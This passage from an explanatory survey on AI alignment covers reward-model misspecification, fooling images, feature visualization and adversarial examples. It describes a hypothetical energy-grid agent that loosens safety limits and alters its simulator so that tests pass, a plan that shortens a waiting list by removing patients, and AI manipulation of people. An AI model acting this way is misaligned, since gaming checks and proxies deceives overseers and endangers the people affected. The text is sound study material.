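$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

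Here, I is the number of bits of information that the value model contains about the designers' preferences. Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, and ε is primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Finally, p is the highest *attainability* of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of the environment could bring it about, averaged over all possible environments.

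The KL term roughly reflects how many bits it takes to identify a good outcome, so it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The attainability term multiplies this because designers have to fix the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified version of the proof, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To be safe on average, the value model needs information about the best choice in every group, and because the groups are independent, the total number of bits is the sum of the bits needed for each.

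The bound can be small. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher figure for a coding agent. They treat an outcome as the record of all the prompts, data and logs the agent will ever see, so specifying one could take terabytes. If designers need a contingency plan that covers millions or billions of such records, they can't provide enough information.

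In the energy-grid example, most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. To reduce the outage count, the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the simulation tests. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

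The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, knowing that a blackout on Monday would be bad doesn't help predict whether a blackout on Tuesday would be bad. But reward models work by generalizing from cases people have judged to similar ones. If the assumption were true, a reward model would be useless on any output outside its training data, even without strong optimization.

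Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption in a second theorem. They group outcomes into classes. All outcomes in a class have the same true value, and different classes are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a class, the chance that the agent could bring about some outcome in it. They argue that this may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable, a class is no more attainable than a single outcome.

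That is plausible for narrow classes but not for broad ones. One broad class contains the outcomes in which the grid keeps running and its operators stay in control. A capable agent could achieve one of these outcomes in almost any environment. If p is 0.9 and the other numbers stay as before, the bound drops from 4 million bits to fewer than 5. The result therefore depends on whether human preferences follow broad patterns that a value model can learn. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

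They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Suppose the agent balances its score against KL divergence from a baseline, instead of fully maximizing the score. The baseline is a random choice among the best policies available without any information. Then, however few bits the designers can provide, some combination of value model and optimization strength makes the agent do better than contemporary value. The only condition is that the baseline policies sometimes differ in how well they perform.

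This is because under very weak optimization, the change in true value is approximately the optimization strength times the covariance between proxy score and true value. So any value model whose score has a positive covariance with true value helps at first. In Gans's example, true value also rose before it fell. But designers can't use the theorem to find the right optimization strength or to work out how much they would gain from it.

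### Rewarding steps towards a goal

An error in a reward model can be harmful without being unusual or extreme. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies one that can easily arise in training, where the model rewards progress towards a goal as if that progress were valuable in itself.

Their example has three states. The agent begins in a waiting state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of succeeding. Leaving takes it to a preparatory state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

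Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and an attempt to leave succeeds one time in 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the value model is correct except that it scores the preparatory state 1 instead of −1. Under this model, the full cycle averages about 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state forever averages 1. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce.

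Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for value models that mix the true reward of a state with the future reward a person would expect from it. No matter how small the share of expected future reward is, the agent gets stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach again. The 2e bound still holds, but the error of 2 is larger than the whole gap between the best and worst averages available, even though it is small compared with a reward of 20.

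Reward models can learn this mistake from human comparisons. Someone choosing between two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but standard training methods assume the choice reflects only the reward earned during the clip. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained with a learned reward model played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward model gave that position a high score. Marklund and colleagues prove severe harm only in the three-state example, and they expect their definition of the mistake to be too strict for real systems.

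### Whether human values are catastrophic for one another

In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the challenge that people's values also differ slightly, so if slight differences lead to disaster under strong optimization, people should be as worried about each other as about AI systems. The general argument, as he understands it, is not specific to machines. It holds that two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but differ over a much larger range of possibilities, so the best outcome by one standard is no better than a random outcome by the other.

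Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. They agree on a lot, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat a perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky considers a loss of all value. Taken to its extreme, the argument would give people reason to distrust even their future selves, whose values might change slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create a far better future than an AI that only wanted paperclips. He also thinks that if the argument fails between people, we may learn something about how far it applies to AI systems.

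One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that people need only limited resources to satisfy their selfish wishes, and that concern for others would then guide how they used the rest. He answers that if this solves the problem for people, developers might be able to give AI systems values that are just as easily satisfied.

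It also matters that no person has ever had the power to rearrange the universe. On this view, the main danger is unlimited optimization, and limiting it would protect people from one another as well as from AI.

The theorems suggest a further reply, that the kind of difference matters. Two people who care about the same things but weigh them slightly differently would lose little under each other's rule, like the agent that lost 1%. But if one person gives no weight to something the other considers essential, such as personal freedom, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to them as it would to a machine.

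## Images that maximize a classifier's score

The proofs show that a value model can give its highest score to a worthless option, but they don't show that trained networks do this. Image classifiers are a good test, because anyone can look at the highest-scoring image. A classifier scores an image for each class on a fixed list, which might include "starfish" and "baseball". If we use one to find the best picture of a starfish, its starfish score is the proxy score, and the true value is how well the image shows a starfish.

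### How the search works

An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 150,528 numbers. To find an image that scores highly, a program can start with random noise or a plain image and follow the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, for hundreds or thousands of small steps. If S_c(x) is the score of image x for class c, and η is a small step size, each step computes

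$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x S_c(x_t)$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this method to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They credit the idea to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. They maximized the raw score S_c, not the probability that the network reports, which is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

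A search can raise this probability without making the image any more like class c. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 4 and 4, which gives the first a probability of 58%. Lowering the other two scores to 0 raises that probability to 99%, even though the first score is still 5. Simonyan and colleagues got less distinct pictures when they maximized the probability instead of the score. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better pictures from raw scores, but they suggest the probability may simply be harder to optimize.

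If nothing else constrains the search for a high-scoring image, the result is mostly noise. Olah and colleagues describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns that don't occur in real life but produce a very strong response in the classifier. A long search also brings out traces of the real object, but the patterns still dominate. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why these patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be that many networks shrink the image as they process it, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

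### Fooling images

A *fooling image* is unrecognizable to people, but a classifier labels it with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images for LeNet, a network that recognized handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%, and AlexNet, which classified ImageNet photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. The program stored the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picked a stored image, changed it at random, and used the result to replace the stored image for any class in which the result scored higher. One version of the program changed pixels independently. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Visitors to a website had already bred recognizable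 pictures with this second version by choosing the images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that selection by a classifier would do the same.

| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved for digits, either version | 99.99% |
| Evolved for photograph classes, independent pixels | 21.59% |
| Evolved for photograph classes, patterned | 88.11% |
| Real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | 86.7% |
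| All real photographs in the test | 60.3% |

Most of the evolved images were unrecognizable. Even when it varied each pixel independently, the search found images in 45 photograph classes that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average training image plus a little noise. The resulting images were also mostly unrecognizable, and AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%.

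The patterned images still contained features of their classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. These features distinguish a class from the other 999, and the search gained little by adding the rest of the object. Many images repeated one feature many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. More buttons meant a higher "remote control" score, even beyond the number a real remote control would have.

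A classifier's confidence is an odd measure of how good a picture is. These networks were trained only to tell certain kinds of image apart, and they had no "none of these" option. But when an image gave no good reason to choose one class, they could have spread their probability over many, and often they did not.

Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and searched again for images that it would classify with high confidence. For digits, they repeated this until they had 15 networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the last network's training data, yet new fooling images still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. For photographs, a single round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but this required an extra class about seven times as large as the others.

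The retrained photograph classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the website into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the program that drew the patterns, rather than whether an image showed anything recognizable. If so, it would be a weak defence against a search that produces images in another style.

Requiring several networks to agree helped only partly. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximize the average confidence of three different networks, the median confidence was still 65%, and images for 231 classes reached at least 90%.

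### Newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and on two later photograph classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and gave the search more tries. With independent pixels, the median confidence was as follows.

| Network | 8,000 tries per class | 50,000 tries per class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% |
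| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% |

AlexNet therefore seemed to resist random-looking pixels in the original experiment mostly because the search was limited. ViT-B/16, the most recent design of the three, was the easiest to fool.

An even simpler search also worked. It starts from a black image and repeatedly changes one colour value of one randomly chosen pixel, keeping the change if the confidence rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 96.9% for AlexNet, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, and the search had changed between 1% and 4% of the image. The average confidence was only 75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50, so some of their classes were much harder to imitate.

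Gupta and colleagues then added a fooling class but retrained only each network's last layer, which is a weaker remedy than training a new network. With three times as many tries, the simple search again reached medians above 97%. But the evolutionary search with independent pixels failed against the retrained ResNet-50, where its median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%.

The problem also affects networks without a fixed list of classes. OpenCLIP networks represent images and captions as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matching pairs point in similar directions. The score for a pair is its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran the one-value-at-a-time search on a white image to match captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". The results look like blank pages with a few coloured dots. On average they scored 0.331,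 compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class and 0.176 for a blank page. In 94.1% of cases, the intended caption was the best match among 1,000. A similar search against DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions, succeeded in 85.8% of cases.

The search changed only about 440 of the 150,528 colour values in each OpenCLIP image. With the same number of random dots, OpenCLIP ranked the intended caption first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. In the proof by Cross and colleagues, the highest score is on a thin spike that random search would almost certainly miss. Random search would miss these images too, but here the score rises a little with each well-chosen dot, so a search that keeps small improvements can find them.

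### Making the images recognizable

In *feature visualization*, researchers also use this kind of search to learn what a network responds to. The target can be a class or a unit inside the network. Researchers constrain the search because they need recognizable pictures.

Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty for extreme pixel values:

$$\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda\,\|x\|_2^2$$

Here, zero stands for the average training image. The penalty pulls every pixel back towards that average, so a change remains only if it raises the score enough to outweigh the penalty. The resulting pictures contain recognizable parts, such as dog faces and cup handles. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several constraints because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognizable images.

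One of the main types of constraint that Olah and colleagues describe is a penalty on high frequencies, which directly targets fine-grained noise. The program can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step. But edges also consist of high frequencies, so both methods discourage real outlines along with the noise.

Another constraint requires the image to keep its score when it moves. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image by a small random amount, T. In effect, it maximizes the average score

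$$E_T\big[S_c(T(x))\big]$$

A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place scores poorly on this average. The dot images are an extreme example of such patterns. In a test on 64 captions, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues found that cropping the images to their central 90% reduced the success rate from 94% to 5%, and a slight blur reduced it to 19%. The images also rarely worked on other networks, even another version of OpenCLIP.

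Olah and colleagues also had the program adjust broad and fine waves that add up to the image, instead of separate pixels. They scaled the waves to match photographs, where broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones, so fine patterns build up more slowly. They also separated colours that usually vary together. These changes don't affect any image's score, so the highest-scoring image stays the same. But they change the direction of the steepest climb, so a search that stops at a nearby peak may stop at a different one. Olah and colleagues aren't sure how much the method steers the search to better peaks and how much it only speeds the search up. They combined it with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes of size, over 2,560 steps.

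Making the images clearer can lower their scores. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on pixel values to their gradient ascent, average confidence fell from 99.99% to 98.6%. With more blurring, some of the pictures were clearer, but many classes never reached 99%.

According to *VITAL* (2025), most feature visualization methods struggle to produce interpretable pictures for newer networks and often repeat the same pattern across the image. *VITAL* gets clearer results by making the network's internal responses to generated images resemble its responses to real photographs, but it still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one method to both older and newer designs, using it to visualize features and to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge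 them.

### DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, introduced a variant now known as DeepDream. It usually starts from an existing photograph, not from noise, and nobody chooses a class to maximize. Instead, the program picks one layer of the network and strengthens whatever that layer already detects. If a_i is the response of unit i in the layer, the target is the sum of squares

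$$\sum_i a_i(x)^2$$

The gradient of each term is 2a_i times the gradient of a_i. A unit with a response of 3 therefore has three times as much influence on the next step as an equally sensitive unit with a response of 1. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it more birdlike, which makes the bird units respond more strongly, and this feedback loop continues until a detailed bird appears.

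Early layers respond to simple features, so strengthening one produces strokes and ornaments, while strengthening a later layer, which responds to whole objects, can fill the sky with animals. The result also depends on the photograph. Horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves turn into birds and insects. To remove the photograph's influence, Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from pure noise and repeatedly zoomed in on the result.

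### What comes from the network

A picture produced in this way can reflect what the network learned, the effect of pushing its score to an extreme, or the constraints on the search. When Mordvintsev and colleagues searched for dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms, which seem to reflect something the network learned. General rules about smoothness or shifts contain nothing about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. The researchers suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

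But the picture doesn't show that the network needs an arm to recognize a dumbbell. Maximization adds anything that raises the score, even if the score would have been high enough without it. Photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would better test whether the network needs the arm. The extra buttons on the evolved remote control probably also come from maximization, since AlexNet recognized ordinary remote controls without them.

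The realism of a picture may come mostly from the constraints on the search. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that a search for "banana" starting from noise didn't work very well until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) gives a clearer comparison, using searches for images that match a text prompt according to CLIP networks. Adjusting pixels directly produced noise. Adding random shifts and pixel noise, and averaging over several networks, gave the image some structure. Fort and Whitaker then built the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to the full 224 × 224, and adjusted all the layers together, which produced recognizable scenes such as a volcano erupting in Iceland.

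Nothing in the layering refers to volcanoes, so the information about them must have come from the networks. Yet maximizing the score alone had not brought it out. Fort and Whitaker also adjusted the target by hand, for example by subtracting a score for "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from writing the prompt into the picture as text. They say they have no complete theory of why the layering works so well, and some CLIP networks gave poor results for no obvious reason.

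Testing a picture on a different network is one way to check whether it shows real content. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used the layering method on Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They searched for images whose representation inside Gemma matched that of a word such as "Jupiter", then asked GPT-5 what each image showed. When they told GPT-5 the category, it recognized more than half of the animals, even in images matched at Gemma's first layer, but it recognized almost none of the famous people. Wybitul and colleagues point out that a failure may only mean that the search missed a recognizable image. Many of the images GPT-5 identified would also be hard for a person to make out, so its success doesn't guarantee that people would recognize an image.

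These experiments support the premise that an unrestricted search can find high scores that come largely from error. They also show that a network can contain enough information to draw a volcano and still give a high score to noise. Researchers could improve the search with hand-written rules because they know some general facts about photographs, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and that a starfish is still a starfish when it moves slightly. It is much harder to write equivalent rules for plans to shorten a hospital waiting list.

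## Adversarial examples and value models compared

A search for a fooling image can end at any image, so the result usually looks strange. An *adversarial example* instead starts as an ordinary photograph that a classifier labels correctly. A program then alters it, often too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for AI alignment. How much we can learn from them about value models depends on why adversarial examples exist and whether training can remove them.

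### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' highly non-linear behaviour. A linear function multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

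Suppose a linear function scores an image of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the score the same way. With ε for the size of each change, m for the average size of a weight and n for the number of inputs, the score moves by

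$$\epsilon m n = \frac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

If the attacker chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

$$\epsilon m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.015$$

Suppose the score is the right class's lead over a single rival. A classifier that gave the right answer a 95% probability would give it only 5% after the aligned change, while the random change would make almost no difference. The aligned change has √n times the effect, or 388 times here, so tests with random noise reveal very little about what a directed search can do.

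For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increased the network's error. They changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

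The linear account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so they tend to make mistakes on the same altered inputs.

The linear account is wrong if taken literally, though. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the account predicts that a photograph and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Small effects could still add up across pieces if most pieces push the output in the same direction, but the linear account doesn't explain why they would.

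High dimensions can cause errors even in a very simple task. Zack Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on ten million random tests. Yet its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points on the spheres themselves, which were within the training distribution.

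### Real but fragile features

Neither account explains why a network would rely on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that it does so because those patterns really do predict the right label. If a label y is either 1 or −1, a feature f is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

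$$E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether it is robust or not.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a standard network put it in a different class. They then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

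| How they chose the wrong labels | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% |
| Always the same wrong class for each true class | 43.7% |
| No alteration, correct labels | 95.3% |

Random guessing would score 10%. In the second row, everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still learned from the invisible alterations something true about real photographs.

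On this account, the network has done what it was trained to do, and more data of the same kind wouldn't make it ignore the fragile patterns. The length of the waiting list in the surgery example is such a feature, because among ordinary plans a shorter list means that fewer sick people are waiting.

Fragile features probably don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some that don't use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

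### Training against attacks

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which includes attacks in the training process. It looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where L is the network's error and Δ is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that move no colour value by more than 4/255. For each training image, a program searches for the permitted change that increases the error most. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered image, which keeps its original label. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's remaining mistakes were still highly confident.

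Adversarial training also changes the images that a search for the highest class score produces. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran such a search on an adversarially trained classifier, without the smoothness penalties or random shifts used in feature visualization. They started from random images with roughly the colours and broad shapes of the chosen class, and limited how far the search could move from them. The resulting images were varied and recognizable. They explain that adversarial training penalizes a network whenever a tiny change to an image alters its output, so its score depends on changes that people can see, such as added stripes that turn a horse into a zebra. High accuracy was not the reason, since the classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly.

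Santurkar and colleagues also measured the quality of these images. The images beat a leading image generator, 259 to 233, on a measure that depends on how confidently another network classifies them. They did much worse on a measure that compares their statistics with those of real photographs, scoring 36.0 against the generator's 7.4 (lower is better). The researchers suggest that the first measure was too generous because their images are in effect adversarial examples, which can also produce high confidence in networks they weren't made for.

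*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives results for the most robust classifier on each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs sorted into 100 classes.

| Dataset | Largest permitted change | Correct under attack | Correct on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
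|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Making a network larger doesn't make it robust unless it also has a defence. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), attacks reduced the accuracy of three sizes of image-search network to below 1.6%. Adversarial training does work better with larger networks and datasets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with both but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

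These figures cover only one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, accuracy was lower than random guessing.

A robust classifier may also draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the outputs of an image generator, so that every image contained something like an object, for images that one robust classifier would call, say, a lion and another a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority of the other viewers matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

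The scores of the four classifiers in the study show only that people didn't consistently side with any one of them, because two classifiers that disagree about every image must average exactly 50% between them. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used in the search, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better were no closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs.

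Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how wide a range of images, beyond real examples, a classifier accepts as members of a class. They collected images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many independent ways those images varied. For CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, 250 for the most robust networks and 10 for real photographs. Only the most robust networks produced any recognizable images, and only for a few classes.

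These estimates may exaggerate the difference. Each search began with random noise and stopped as soon as confidence passed 90%, so the images may have kept much of the noise's variety. But the estimates do show that the networks assign high confidence to a vast range of images that people would reject.

### How the search for a plan differs

An attacker who alters photographs must stay close to a real image, while an AI system choosing a plan may be free to consider anything. This freedom makes the danger greater for a value model, because adversarial training offers no protection beyond the changes it covered. Developers also know that an altered photograph should get the same label as the original, but they have no such label for a radically new plan. The lack of a limit can make errors easier to notice, however, because a bizarre plan may alarm anyone who reads it, while an adversarial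 example looks normal by design. A doctor who saw the paperwork plan would probably have stopped it.

Attackers also need a motive and some access to the system, and developers can try to keep them out. An agent that plans by searching for high scores has complete access to its own value model, and every decision it makes involves a search that can exploit the model's errors. This again makes the danger greater, although researchers disagree about whether trained agents plan this way. The danger is smaller in one respect, because the agent only seeks the highest score, whereas an attacker can aim for the most harmful mistake.

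*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an aligned system that outsiders can exploit isn't necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and fix the weakness, though even superintelligent systems might never become fully robust. Self-repair also depends on the system having the right goals. If the weakness is in the value model, an agent that uses that model to judge repairs may score the repaired version lower and leave the flaw in place.

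Errors in a value model are harder to exploit than errors in an image classifier in one respect. An attacker can set every pixel to any permitted number, but an agent has to bring an outcome about. The dot images that fooled OpenCLIP mostly stopped fooling it after a slight crop, and a plan that scores well only if thousands of details turn out exactly right would probably fail in practice too. This is less reassuring when the value model scores text, because the agent controls every word of a reply or a written proposal. Harmful plans can also succeed without precise execution. For example, removing patients from a waiting list shortens it even if the staff do it carelessly.

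Researchers usually attack a classifier that stays fixed, so they can keep trying until something works. Developers can update a value model after seeing what a search finds, which reduces the danger if someone notices the error before it does serious harm. But the correction has to cover more than the case that prompted it. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their digit classifier on images that had fooled it, new images still fooled it.

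### Whether training can remove the errors

Davis's essay revisits a disagreement from 2018. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", special inputs that break the intended labelling and that a powerful intelligence could find. He didn't think more computing power alone would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that going from classifying most altered images correctly to classifying all of them only requires a larger network and more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

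Davis tentatively thinks the later evidence favours Christiano. Madry and colleagues had to allow quite large changes to the images before their attack made an adversarially trained digit classifier fail often. The attack then changed the digits in ways people could see, for example by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. This suggests that the classifier had learned something close to what people see, although the altered images also contained some meaningless specks.

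Davis also thinks learned models are less likely than hand-written ones to leave out a whole part of human values, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. Image generators include nostrils when they produce faces, even though nobody wrote a rule requiring them. But he warns that these models may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. Reznik and Salvatore's 2026 results weaken the case for his optimism about images, because they show that robust networks still differ from people when a search moves far from real photographs.

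One reader replied that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and the right answer for each. For images, developers can permit every change below a fixed size and assume the label stays the same. Neither step works for an AI system that might do anything. A small edit to a plan can reverse its value, for example by changing "remind patients who miss a renewal" to "remove patients who miss a renewal". Developers would have to ask people to judge the new plans, which is slow and expensive. The reader added that people's judgements might have adversarial examples too.

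Even if this reply is right, adversarial training could still help value models. Developers can search for high-scoring plans, ask people to judge them, and train on the answers. But they lack an easy-to-apply rule that gives the right answer for every plan within a known range.

### Whether human judgement has adversarial examples

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that human values probably have the same weakness as trained networks. People form their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and he suspects that their judgements make sense only in a small, hard-to-define set of situations. An AI system could then do damage while trying to help. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them temptations they couldn't resist. If it tried to find out what people most want, it might in effect be searching for adversarial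 examples to their values.

Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation, and he thinks attackers have the advantage. An AI system trying to manipulate someone could easily check whether the person has adopted a new belief, and so learn from its successes. A system that defends people would have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

One objection is that an image classifier can be wrong by the standard of human judgement, but there seems to be no further standard by which someone's deepest values could be wrong. Another is that a person faced with a completely alien situation might feel indifferent rather than choose at random. Dai replies that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, and the picture can be wrong. For example, an ineffective charity may appeal to donors because it triggers their sense of helping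 others without giving much help. He also thinks some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone could defend after long reflection seems to deserve more weight than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

The objection is stronger against calling a settled value mistaken than against calling a particular judgement mistaken. If someone approves a plan but would reject it after learning the facts and thinking it over, developers have good reason to treat the approval as an error. Such errors are enough to cause trouble for value models, because developers train reward models on particular judgements, often quick ones.

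Unlike an image classifier, people can defend themselves by noticing that they are confused, stopping and reasoning explicitly. Human reasoning has worked in circumstances very different from those in which it evolved. Dai accepts that this helps, but points out that reasoning can be slow or biased by what people want to believe. He gives cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of other people exploiting the weakness, and expects a much stronger optimizer to exploit it more effectively.

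Experiments on vision offer some direct evidence. Davis describes work by Gaziv and colleagues, who optimized pictures to change the answers of adversarially trained networks and then showed them to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The pictures changed people's answers too. Gaziv and colleagues limited each change to a size of 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size, as it does with networks.

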